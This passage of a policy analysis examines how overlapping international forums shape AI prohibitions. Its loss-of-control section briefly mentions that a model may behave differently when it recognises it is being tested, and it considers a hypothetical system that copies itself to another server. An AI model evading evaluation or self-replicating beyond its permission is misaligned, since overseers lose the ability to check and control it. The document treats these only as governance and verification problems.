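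One of their examples is trade in genetically modified crops, where the WTO, the FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO) do different jobs. The WTO's food safety agreement, for instance, refers to standards from a joint FAO and WHO commission instead of setting its own. But this arrangement did not help the Cartagena Protocol, which the WTO panel declined to take into account in 2006. A division of labour can still leave the most important decision with an institution that one side prefers.

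In *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, Pratt (2018) tested whether deference goes together with such a division, using more than 2,000 policy documents from international organisations working on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. Pratt recorded when one organisation accepted another's authority, as the UN Security Council did when it endorsed counterterrorism rules from the Financial Action Task Force, a smaller body that fights money laundering.

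Pratt found that organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to make rules on separate parts of a subject, and that organisations with weaker member states tended to defer to those with more powerful ones. The statistical models covered between 3,343 and 3,718 observations and controlled for shared membership, among other things. The second finding is consistent with Drezner's argument that overlap favours powerful states, though efficiency also mattered.

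Richard Clark's *Pool or Duel?* (2021) argues that international economic organisations are more likely to cooperate, for example by financing projects jointly, when their leading member states are geopolitically aligned. If this also holds for AI, the OECD and the G7 should continue to work together easily, but the OECD and China's WAICO are much less likely to adopt a shared approach.

Order can also develop over time. Elsig, Kim and colleagues argue that regime complexes become more hierarchical as the links between their institutions intensify. But a more orderly complex does not necessarily have stricter rules. Two organisations can divide their work perfectly and still both adopt weak standards, or one can defer to a rule that prohibits nothing. If weaker states adopted an AI ban in their own forum, Pratt's findings suggest that the forum could later come under pressure to accept a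 softer text from a body with more powerful members.

### Does overlap change what governments do?

Pratt's *Race to the Bottom?*, the 2018 draft whose model appeared earlier, comes closer to measuring strictness. It examines whether a government's policies change after it gains access to another institution. For elections, Pratt counted the organisations a government could invite to monitor its vote. Jordan had one in 1986 and four in 1989. For development finance, Pratt counted the development banks to which a country belonged.

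The method, *difference-in-differences*, compares changes over time in two groups. If election scores rise by 0.5 in countries that gain a monitoring organisation and by 0.2 in similar countries that do not, the estimated effect is the difference, 0.3. Pratt matched each country that gained an institution with others that had the same recent history of gains and a similar economy. The table gives the results with controls for national income. The ranges are approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

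| | Election monitoring | Development banks |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1980–2015 | 1996–2015, with gaps |
| Policy measure | Quality of elections, from 1 to 8 | Quality of economic regulation, from −2.65 to 2.26 |
| Country-years after matching | 1,901 | 796 |
| Estimated effect of a new institution | +0.25 | +0.04 |
| Approximate range | +0.05 to +0.46 | −0.01 to +0.09 |

The election result is positive but small. On Pratt's common scale for the two fields, a one-standard-deviation increase in a country's options was associated with an increase of 0.07 standard deviations in election quality, and 0.01 for economic regulation.

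In development finance, Pratt expected an additional bank to have either no effect or a negative one, so a result near zero is not strong evidence for the theory. It is some evidence against the fear that every new forum weakens the rules, because the range leaves little room for a decline. However, the index measures a country's economic regulation in general, so a bank could have relaxed particular loan conditions without changing the index much.

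The published version, *Value differentiation, policy change and cooperation in international regime complexes* (Pratt 2023), compares election observation with forest carbon offsets, which are credits for storing carbon in trees. Pratt still argues that stricter institutions need to offer more valuable benefits. There are still too few binding international AI rules for a study of this kind.

### Weak rules may come first

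States often create forums because they already disagree, so it is hard to tell whether fragmentation weakens rules or whether disagreement causes both the fragmentation and the weak rules. For example, suppose a researcher compares twenty subjects. In ten of them, states agree, keep a single forum and adopt a rule with a strictness of 6. In the other ten, they disagree, set up three more forums and adopt rules with a strictness of 2. The fragmented subjects have rules four points weaker, but closing the extra forums might not make those rules stricter. It could even weaken them further, if one of those forums was the only place where states could agree on a rule as strict as 2.

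In climate policy, for example, Biermann and colleagues stress that the founders of the Asia-Pacific Partnership created it because of the existing climate regime. The United States, one of those founders, had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol, so the partnership cannot explain that refusal. But it could have made it easier for the United States to stay out, or made other countries less willing to accept binding targets.

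The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because states create forums for subjects that are becoming more important, and they would probably make more rules about those subjects anyway. AI forums and AI rules both multiplied after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A researcher who simply compared their numbers over time could attribute rules to the forums that in fact came from general alarm about AI.

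Pratt's study partly addresses this problem by comparing changes instead of levels, which allows for permanent differences between countries, and by concentrating on weaker states, which have little power to create institutions for themselves. But the comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Eastern European countries gained new election monitors around the end of the Cold War, just as they were becoming more democratic for other reasons. And even a weak state can usually decide whether to join a bank, as Armenia did when it joined the Asian and Eurasian development banks.

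The studies of cooperation between organisations have a similar weakness. Friendly governments may encourage their organisations to cooperate and also agree more easily on rules, in which case the cooperation did not produce the agreement. A more convincing test would need a forum that opened or closed for reasons unrelated to how much states agreed.

Case studies can help show whether disagreement or fragmentation came first. In the patent dispute, rich and poor countries were deadlocked in WIPO before the United States moved the subject to the trade talks, so having two forums did not cause the disagreement. But we can't tell from such histories what a single forum would have produced.

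### One AI institution or many?

Cihon and colleagues consider whether states should centralise AI governance, meaning that one global institution would coordinate, oversee or regulate a group of AI issues. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree and weigh six considerations. Two favour centralisation, two count against it, and two depend on how the institution is designed.

One argument for a central body is its political power. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. A central AI institution might have a similar influence on other organisations. But the example should worry supporters of red lines, because the WTO's influence discouraged stricter rules elsewhere. Those supporters would gain from centralisation only if the central body shared their aims.

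Efficiency and participation are also reasons to centralise. Hundreds of environmental agreements each have their own meetings and reports, and smaller countries struggle to keep up. Overlapping AI forums compete for the same scarce technical experts. Campaigners also struggle to follow many forums at once, so fragmentation can exclude some of the people most likely to ask for a ban.

One argument against centralisation, made by Cihon and colleagues, is that large institutions are slow to create and hard to change. The International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for work, had considerable difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, and critics accused the World Health Organization of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. Having many institutions helps less than it seems, because a large company can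 afford to send people to all of them.

Their other argument against a central body is the trade-off between strict rules and wide participation. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left twice, but the weaker obligations still apply to everyone else. A state could similarly demand a softer AI rule as a condition of joining, then leave the other members with the weaker rule.

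Forum shopping could help or hinder strict rules, in their view. Moving the landmine talks to another forum led to a strict treaty, but the United States has led most successful moves between forums. A well-designed central institution might prevent harmful moves but might also prevent useful ones.

Policy coordination also depends on design. Many AI issues involve the same inputs, such as computing power and data, so a rule about chips affects nearly every use of AI and may be easier to manage centrally. But separate institutions sometimes coordinate on their own. The world's main trade agreement and various smaller ones eventually came together in the WTO, though this took decades and involved much forum shopping and inaction.

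Cihon and colleagues don't give a general verdict. They think a well-designed central institution for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". *Fragmentation and the Future*, a journal version, applies the same trade-offs to machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and reaches the same conclusions.

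Their refusal is reasonable, because nobody has a common unit for comparing, say, cheaper meetings with a higher risk of institutional failure. In the meantime, they recommend monitoring whether AI institutions' rules conflict and whether the institutions coordinate and fill gaps. By late 2026 there were few direct conflicts and some coordination, such as the G20's use of OECD principles. There were still no binding international prohibitions, which is the gap that matters most to the red-lines campaign.

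### The case for improving what exists

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) accept in *Global AI governance* that the present regime complex is weak, but would strengthen it before creating a central institution. States distrust each other because they see AI as a source of military and economic advantage, and the international institutions that might reduce this distrust often work badly. A proposal for a powerful new agency would face both problems.

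Roberts and colleagues are particularly sceptical of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. States founded that agency in 1957, but it gained substantive powers only after they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Governments also agreed that nuclear weapons threatened human existence, and inspectors could control a physical bottleneck, nuclear material. Roberts and colleagues think there is no such agreement about AI and no such bottleneck.

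This argument is more persuasive about governing AI in general than about some specific limits. Roberts and colleagues themselves note that the capacity to develop and regulate AI is highly concentrated, so an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce key risks. A ban on one type of advanced system would not need an agency with powers over all AI.

They propose instead that institutions share information, align their targets, form partnerships and create ways to resolve conflicts. They suggest that the OECD could provide expert guidance for now, ideally with a G20 mandate to make it more acceptable to countries outside the OECD. Cooperation could then continue in some forums while others were deadlocked.

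Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that participants in a regime complex can shirk responsibility or break promises, as governments and companies have done with climate pledges. They also note that soft commitments tend to be vague. All G20 members support fairness in AI, for example, but they interpret it very differently when it comes to facial recognition. By early 2023, more than a year after UNESCO's members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics, fewer than a quarter of them had worked with UNESCO to implement its policy tools.

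The proposal has become harder to carry out since 2024. The founding of WAICO and American opposition to the UN's AI bodies make it less likely that the main powers would accept a common source of guidance. Coordination could also weaken rules. Pratt warns that harmonising standards can reduce policy change when stricter institutions already offer more valuable benefits. If coordination means adopting only text that every institution can accept, a strict forum could lose its ban.

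Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) are more enthusiastic about fragmentation. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, they compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another path if one connection fails. They argue that having many forums makes governance more resilient and allows natural experiments, in which some approaches succeed and others fail without stopping the rest.

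The network analogy works well for research, technical standards and advice, where a government can use whichever answer is best. It works less well for prohibitions, because a message rerouted around a broken connection still arrives, but a treaty signed without a holdout does not bind that country. Kerry and colleagues largely concede this for military AI, saying that no broader consensus is possible unless the United States and China agree.

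They also point out that the value of a network grows roughly with the square of its connection points. The number of possible conflicts grows in the same way. Five forums form 10 pairs whose rules could contradict each other, ten form 45, and twenty form 190. Most pairs of AI texts are too vague to conflict today, but this would change if the texts contained precise bans.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, goes further in *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*. It argues that the companies able to navigate the incompatible rules of the EU, China, US states and dozens of other countries will shape AI's future. The article is mainly about how banks, hospitals and other organisations adopt AI. Companies may well be able to adapt to different national rules for credit decisions, but that is little evidence about whether governments can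 prevent something that none of them should allow.

### What is different about a prohibition?

Most of these arguments concern cooperation in general, where any additional effort may be worthwhile. For a red line, it helps to consider separately whether a forum adopts the ban, how strict the text is, how much of the dangerous activity it covers, and whether states comply, because having several forums can help with one of these and make another worse.

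Additional forums improve the chance of adoption most when they have different members or voting rules. If a proposed ban has an independent one-in-five chance in each of four forums, the probability that at least one adopts it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. But the same few powerful governments belong to many AI forums and bring the same objections to each. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that these governments will accept the ban at all, and that if they do, each forum has an independent two-in-three chance of adopting it. The chance of adoption is still one in five with one forum, but it rises only to just under 30 per cent with four. Adding more forums with the same members cannot raise it above 30 per cent.

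Extra forums also take up diplomats' time. If supporters spread their diplomats across four forums and the chance in each falls to 5 per cent, the combined chance is about 19 per cent, slightly lower than if they had concentrated on one. The odds are also worse if a ban needs several institutions to act, because any of them can block it. For example, one might have to define the prohibited system, another inspect laboratories and a third impose penalties. With an 80 per cent chance at each step, all three succeed only about half the time.

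Having several forums is more likely to help supporters of a ban if any one forum can adopt the whole ban and at least one lets them proceed without the main objectors. Opponents benefit more if each forum can wait for the others, because they can then keep sending the proposal to another forum without having to defeat it in any of them.

A choice of forums helps supporters most directly in getting strict rules, because they can leave out the states that insist on a weak text, as they did with the three weapons bans. The rules then usually bind fewer states. The Kigali Amendment avoided this trade-off, but it had American support and money for developing countries.

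Separate agreements can sometimes extend a ban to many countries without a single worldwide negotiation. Five regional treaties prohibit nuclear weapons in Latin America, the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Together they cover more than 100 countries, although they left the arsenals of the nuclear powers in place. Regional AI bans could add up in the same way if their definitions matched, but extra forums would add no coverage if the same willing countries joined each one.

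Compliance with a strict ban depends on whether a state that breaks it can find another institution willing to approve of its conduct. The UN Convention against Torture, for example, allows no exceptions. Pratt cites a study with Julia Morse in which the United States and Kyrgyzstan each claimed to comply with weaker human rights institutions, and argued that those institutions should have jurisdiction instead of the convention. Neither government had to reject the ban openly. A government accused of crossing an AI red line could do the same if another forum had adopted a looser definition of the prohibited system.

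## What does the theory predict for particular AI red lines?

Governments are unlikely to treat every AI red line the same way. A ban on AI-generated images of child abuse asks almost nothing of an army, but a ban on self-improving systems could cost a leading state its technological lead. Four properties of a red line probably do most to decide which forum each government prefers:

- The number of states that must comply. If two or three states can make the rule work, they have little reason to admit others to the talks, because every new participant can ask for something in return. If each state's compliance brings some benefit on its own, supporters can start without the holdouts. If nearly every state must comply, a single holdout can demand a weaker text.
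- The existence of a focal institution. Governments that are content with its rules will insist that the subject belongs there, and the others will look for a way out. If no forum has that position, several can write their own versions.
- The chance of catching a breach. A government gives up more when it can see its rivals doing the same. If it can't, it will prefer a text without binding force, or a small group whose members can watch each other.
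- The cost to the leading states. If the cost is small, the choice of forum should hardly matter, because they would accept the rule anywhere. If it is large, they will favour forums where they can block a text.

The last two properties interact. Suppose a state gains *g* by breaking a rule, is caught with probability *d*, and loses *L* if caught. It will comply if *d* × *L* is greater than *g*. If *L* is 10 and *g* is 2, the state will comply as long as the chance of detection is above 20 per cent, but if *g* is 8, the chance must be above 80 per cent. If *g* is 8 and *L* is only 6, no inspection can make the state comply, because it gains from breaking the rule even if it is certain to be caught.

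How much a government values breaching a red line also depends on what it believes. A government convinced that a self-improving system would escape its control has no reason to build one, with or without inspectors. Much of the uncertainty about the most serious red lines comes from not knowing how many leaders believe this now, or how many will in two years.

The predictions below are inferences from the theory and run to the end of 2028 unless otherwise stated. Their confidence levels are based on judgement rather than calculation. High confidence means about four chances in five, moderate about two in three, and low only slightly better than even.

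### The six domains

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* held six workshops in five countries in the six months after its launch. They report that the same six domains came up at every one: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, offensive cyber capability, autonomous weapons, and *CBRN uplift* (AI help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons).

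This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the same campaign convened all the workshops and people who accept such an invitation probably favour red lines already. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), the record of a London workshop with 76 experts from 16 countries, lists seven domains. One is human rights and justice, which includes political surveillance, and another is AI control of critical infrastructure. Surveillance is not among the campaign's six domains, although the campaign uses it as an example of a red line.

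The table applies the four properties to the six domains. The entries are judgements too.

| Domain | States that must comply | Focal institution | Chance of catching a breach | Cost to leading states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A few, mainly the US and China | None | Low | Very high |
| Children's safety | Each one helps | National police and regulators, backed by treaties | Good for abuse images, low for manipulation | Low |
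| Mass manipulation | Each one helps, but campaigns cross borders | None | Low | Medium |
| CBRN uplift | A few before a model's release, nearly all once its weights are public | Existing weapons treaties | Medium | Low for civilian models |
| Offensive cyber capability | A few before a model's release, nearly all once its weights are public | UN cybersecurity talks, for general norms only | Low | High |
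| Autonomous weapons | Any army that could use them | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Low | High |

### What national rules already prohibit

Diplomats often borrow wording from national law, so it helps to know what governments have already banned at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil, India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers searched official texts published by 30 July 2026 for provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding, to distinguish jurisdictions without a rule from those nobody had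 examined.

The 101 relevant documents contain 127 prohibitions. Of these, 90 prohibit a use, 24 prohibit a capability and 13 prohibit a harmful outcome, whatever the system's design. The international debate gives much more weight to capabilities, which a regulator can test for before a model is released.

The capability bans are also weaker in law, with a fifth of them binding, compared with about half of the bans on uses. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability bans. No prohibition of any kind defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect, and 56 per cent do not mention how breaches would be detected.

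Countries have the fewest provisions on the AI risks that could do the most harm. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on CBRN uplift and none on offensive cyber capability. They found more provisions on loss of control, but nearly three quarters of these come from the United Arab Emirates, and four of the five Emirati documents in the study are not binding.

These counts cover only published civilian rules, not defence or national security, so some governments may have secret limits on cyber weapons. The study also leaves out the United States and China, and the researchers chose the twenty places for their variety, so the results may not hold for other countries. Prohibitions are most common where legislators could add them to existing criminal or online-safety law, and no such law existed for self-improving machines, so the thin coverage doesn't show that governments object to strict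 limits.

The gap does mean that negotiators have no common wording to start from. The four approaches to loss of control in the study differ in kind:

- Emirati ethics principles say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people.
- New South Wales, an Australian state, asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and a switch that stops the system immediately.
- India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions.
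- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI obliges developers not to proceed in certain circumstances.

Suppose an AI system that runs a company's website copies itself to a second server to keep the site online. The Emirati principle probably allows this because the system has harmed and deceived nobody, but the New South Wales limit on self-replication might not. Under the Indian rule, the answer depends on whether copying is a critical action, and under the European rule, it depends on the developer's assessment of the risk. A government avoids having to change its law if an international forum adopts its wording, so each government has a reason to prefer a forum that is likely to do so.

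The largest powers also differ. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear near "safety" in policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest were health and security in the EU, robustness and reliability in the United States, and stability and testing in China. They conclude that the three are regulating different things under the same name. Counting nearby words is an indirect way to study policy, and the American texts include an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked. But the result fits the different meanings of "human control" in Britain's proposed compact and in Chinese practice.

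By the end of 2028, at least two forums will probably adopt texts on human control of AI that classify the same system differently (moderate confidence). The prediction will be wrong if the main forums copy a single definition from one another, as the Council of Europe copied the OECD's definition of an AI system.

### Loss of control

This domain includes the proposed ban on self-copying and self-improving systems. The campaign would also ban systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

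Few states would have to comply at first, because developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the members of NATO would sign an agreement and that some much less capable states would not. A state outside the agreement could catch up quickly if it got the chips. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice.

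A draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) would require its parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent states outside the treaty from developing superintelligence. This clause might appeal to the great powers, but it gives all other states a reason to want a forum where they have a vote.

Compliance with a limit on AI self-improvement would be hard to check. Participants in the London workshop noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, so any such limit has to draw a line at an arbitrary point in a continuous process. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. A cap on computing power is easier to inspect, but better algorithms can produce the same capability with less computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier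 AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how governments could verify limits on research itself, but leaves open which research they should restrict.

The leading states would also give up more here than in any other domain. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless the parties can switch off each other's chips, Finke expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. In the earlier formula, *g* is then large, while *d* and *L* are small.

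The United States and China will therefore probably keep this subject in bilateral talks and accept only general promises there (moderate confidence). Their most likely tactic is forum shopping, since a bilateral channel excludes states that would ask for inspections or a share of the benefits. China will probably also support broad statements about human control at the UN and in WAICO, where they would require little of it. The prediction is wrong if either government accepts a binding limit on what AI systems can do, with outside inspection, in any forum.

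Middle powers have no frontier developers to restrain and no seat in the bilateral talks, so they will probably prefer the UN, the G20 and the AI summits. They will probably try to influence the rules by supplying tests and definitions. Their position is weak even in testing. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

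The middle powers probably won't copy the landmine campaign by adopting a ban without the United States and China (high confidence), because such a treaty would leave most of the relevant developers free to continue. The EU could give the treaty more force by excluding foreign systems from its market, but that would risk another dispute like the one over genetically modified crops. This prediction would be wrong if a group of states that included neither the United States nor China signed a binding ban on self-improving systems.

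The two governments' actions so far fit the prediction about bilateral talks. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

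When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned there that regulation could hamper innovation. These events don't test the prediction, because they happened before it was made.

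A serious accident is the most likely reason the prediction would fail. Leaders could conclude from it that building such a system would harm their own country, and states are most willing to create new institutions after a crisis.

### Children's safety

This domain combines two prohibitions with different prospects. One would bar AI systems from generating child sexual abuse material, and the other would bar them from hidden or manipulative interactions with children.

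Governments already agree on most of the first prohibition, a ban on using AI to generate child sexual abuse material. A 2000 protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires its more than 170 parties to criminalize such material. The United States and China are both parties to the protocol, although the United States never ratified the convention itself. Neither country would give up any military or economic advantage by accepting the ban.

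Police can seize images and regulators can test public chatbots, so enforcement does not require an international inspector. The Future Society reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission have opened formal investigations into AI companies over sexualised images of children.

One country's strict rule can also protect children elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model's ability to produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training. If a developer removes that ability because one large market requires it, the developer may find it simplest to sell the same model everywhere. This protection does not extend to models whose weights are public.

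Governments will therefore probably deal with AI-generated child abuse images through national law and existing treaties, with hardly any forum shopping (high confidence). They will still disagree about details. In 2002, for example, the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appear to show minors, while other countries prohibit them. The prediction fails if a major government blocks a ban on AI-generated abuse material in an existing forum, or moves the issue to another forum to weaken the ban.

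Manipulative interactions are a harder subject for a red line because the harm to a child may appear months later and experts disagree about how much influence counts as manipulation. Some participants in the London workshop feared that broad bans would restrict children's freedom of expression. Participants also expected companies to lobby against strict rules and threaten to withdraw their services.

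Companies can also adapt to these rules in one country without changing their products elsewhere, for example by checking users' ages or switching off a companion chatbot. A strict rule in a large market may therefore do little for children in other countries unless it requires changes to the underlying model.

European governments will probably take the question of how AI products may interact with children to the Council of Europe and UN child-rights bodies, while the United States challenges foreign rules in bilateral trade talks (moderate confidence). The American tactic would be forum shopping, similar to the bilateral trade deals that followed the Doha Declaration. The prediction fails if the United States supports a common international rule on the subject, or if its trade negotiators leave other countries' rules alone.

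### The other four domains

| Domain | Who will prefer which forum | Likeliest tactic | What would refute the prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass manipulation | European states: the Council of Europe and human rights bodies. China and Russia: UN texts that stress sovereignty. US: national rules | Strategic inconsistency, through rival definitions of manipulation | The US, the EU and China accept one test for manipulation | Moderate |
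| CBRN uplift | Most states: the existing weapons treaties. US and China: their own testing bodies for technical detail | Extending existing rules, with little forum shopping | A major power founds a new treaty body for the subject, or argues that the old treaties do not cover AI | Moderate |
| Offensive cyber capability | US, China and Russia: bilateral talks and UN forums that work by consensus. Weaker states: the General Assembly | Forum shopping by the main powers, to keep their own operations out of any rule | One of the three accepts a binding limit that covers its military and intelligence services | High |
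| Autonomous weapons | Supporters of a ban: a separate treaty process. Military powers: the Geneva talks | Competitive regime creation by supporters, delay by opponents | The US and Russia accept a binding ban in Geneva, or the talks fail and supporters start nothing elsewhere by the end of 2029 | Moderate |

CBRN uplift is the only one of these four red lines for which the leading states have already accepted much of the underlying prohibition. Nearly all states have renounced chemical and biological weapons, so they would give up little by accepting a rule against civilian models that help make such weapons. Several participants in the London workshop wanted to apply the existing treaties to AI through court rulings because they feared that a new treaty would be weaker.

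However, the treaties differ in what they can check. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspectors, and in March 2026 it published a report on how people might misuse AI in its field. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and its members decide by consensus. An agreed AI rule should therefore come sooner for chemical weapons than for biological ones (low confidence), even though a biological weapon could spread further.

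No comparable prohibition exists for offensive cyber capability. Many governments break into foreign computer networks, and a model that finds weaknesses for an attacker can also find them for the engineer who repairs them. The campaign's wording concerns the uncontrolled release of such systems, so a government could accept that wording, restrict public access and keep the capability for its own agencies.

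Rival definitions of mass manipulation are likely because governments worry about different victims and culprits. One government may want to stop companies from deceiving users, while another wants to stop foreigners from influencing its citizens. The campaign's example also depends on proving that a system is more persuasive than human experts, and no forum has an agreed test for that.

For autonomous weapons, the prediction is based more on the earlier weapons bans than on the four properties. It extends to the end of 2029 because supporters may wait for the result of the Geneva talks in 2028.

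### Does the theory apply to secret military programmes?

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) argues that regime theory covers only part of the subject. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at least as well as people in many fields. Max uses "low" AGI for commercial systems that the public can use, and "high" AGI for systems that states develop for defence, intelligence and other strategic purposes.

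Max accepts that the many overlapping bodies for commercial AI form something like a regime complex. But strategic AI develops inside rival blocs, such as NATO and China's military programmes. The rivals share no norms, do not reveal their capabilities and cannot verify each other's promises. On this view, theories about choosing among institutions do not apply to strategic AI, because the blocs are not several institutions governing one problem.

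The Cold War suggests that rivals can choose a forum without meeting those conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then violated it by secretly building a large biological weapons programme.

Recent evidence also suggests that governments care which forum deals with military AI. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the United States opposed stricter limits in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

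This is only moderate evidence of forum shopping, because the texts differed as well as the forums. The promise in Shenzhen is much easier to accept than a treaty. Bessent referred once to "any" military decisions and once to "major" ones, and an officer who approves a machine's plan without reading it is still involved. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

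Max's objection is therefore stronger against some predictions than others. Regime theory can help predict where rivals will negotiate and what kind of text they will sign, but it is a poor guide to what they will build in secret afterwards. Secrecy also makes it hard for researchers to find the relevant rules. Schwab and colleagues excluded defence partly because they could not tell an unpublished rule from one that did not exist.

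Max expects cooperation on commercial AI to continue alongside strategic rivalry, and compares this to the EU and Russia, which kept trading energy after their political relations broke down in 2014. But most of that trade collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so cooperation on commercial AI may be just as vulnerable in a crisis.

Max's account of the boundary between commercial and strategic AI is more useful. Governments can move a technology across it, as the United States did in October 2022 when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China on security grounds. A government could escape a red line the same way. If a civilian forum prohibited self-improving systems, a leading state could exempt its most advanced laboratory by declaring it a matter of national security. Participants in the London workshop expected governments and companies to invoke security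 in this way.

This tactic closely resembles forum shopping, because the government changes the system's category to avoid a forum's rules. If civilian forums start writing specific limits on advanced AI, the leading states will probably insist on broad security exemptions before accepting any (high confidence). The prediction fails if one of these states accepts a limit that expressly covers its own classified systems.

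## What can limit harmful forum shopping?

States change forums because they expect to gain from it, so most remedies are meant to make switching less rewarding or more difficult. These remedies can also block useful switches, such as the one that led to the landmine ban.

### Clauses about which treaty prevails

A *conflict clause* settles in advance which of two treaties prevails if they clash. Negotiators of the Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms argued over one until late in the talks. The result is in the preamble of the Convention on Biological Diversity's text, *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*. Under one paragraph, the protocol "shall not be interpreted as implying a change in the rights and obligations" that parties have under existing agreements. The next paragraph adds that this is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements".

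A grain exporter can cite the first paragraph and an importer the second. Neither creates an obligation, since a preamble only guides the interpretation of the articles. The wording let both sides sign but left the question of priority unresolved. UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity has a similar pair of statements, but in one of its articles.

Treaties can state more clearly which obligations prevail when they conflict. NAFTA, for example, listed several environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, whose specific trade obligations would prevail over its own. A government that could choose between equally effective measures to meet those obligations had to pick the one that conflicted least with NAFTA.

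Even a clear clause binds only the states that accept it, so a government could not use it to defend an AI ban against a WTO complaint from a state that has not accepted it. The clause is more useful against a member that later cites a looser text from another forum to excuse a breach.

Institutions can also try to prevent conflicts before anyone brings a case. *The role of international organizations in preventing conflicts between the SPS Agreement* (Zhao, 2020) examines how the bodies that run the Cartagena Protocol and the WTO's food safety agreement could do this. But both memberships must consent to such cooperation. The biodiversity convention's secretariat spent years asking to observe the WTO's council on intellectual property, where a single member can block the request.

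### When one institution accepts another's rules

Deference between forums can discourage a state from moving, but only if it is reliable. Suppose a state wants no rule at all. One forum is about to adopt a rule with a strictness of 6, another would adopt a rule of 2, and moving is as burdensome to the state as one point of strictness. If the second forum always adopts its own rule, the state gains 3 points by moving. If the second forum adopts the first one's rule with probability *d*, the expected gain is 4(1 − *d*) − 1, so the state still gains on average by moving if *d* is below three quarters.

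The 1992 climate convention, for example, set a lasting boundary with the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol. The convention's commitments cover greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", which left CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, to the protocol. The protocol already required cuts in CFCs, so nobody could weaken those requirements by raising CFCs in the climate talks. The boundary was less helpful for HFCs, because governments could argue about which treaty should cover them.

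A focal institution has the same advantage but a serious drawback. Russia defended the Geneva weapons talks as the proper forum for autonomous weapons, and could then block a treaty there. Other forums have good reason to defer to an existing rule, but less reason to defer to a negotiation that may never produce one. A deadline would help, because nobody could object to another forum stepping in if the lead forum had no text by the agreed date. Deference may also favour the wrong text, since Pratt found that organisations with weaker members are more likely to defer.

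### Shared definitions and evidence

Conflicting rules are harder to write when governments use the same definitions and accept the same facts. The Montreal Protocol's members set up four expert panels in 1989, on science, technology, economics and environmental effects. A 1997 OECD review of the protocol found that the panels' reports were the basis for deciding which controls were necessary and feasible.

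The reports went to a meeting that could act on them. Members could tighten existing cuts through *adjustments*, which bind every party six months after adoption without new ratification. In 1987 they planned to halve the main CFCs by 1998. In 1992 they agreed that rich countries would stop producing them almost entirely by the end of 1995.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI has no such meeting behind it. But another forum could, for example, write the Panel's description of self-copying into a ban, leaving less room for rival definitions, at least for civilian systems. The United States already opposes the Panel, and governments would fight harder over its membership if its descriptions had legal consequences. The Panel would also help little in disputes about values, such as how much surveillance is too much.

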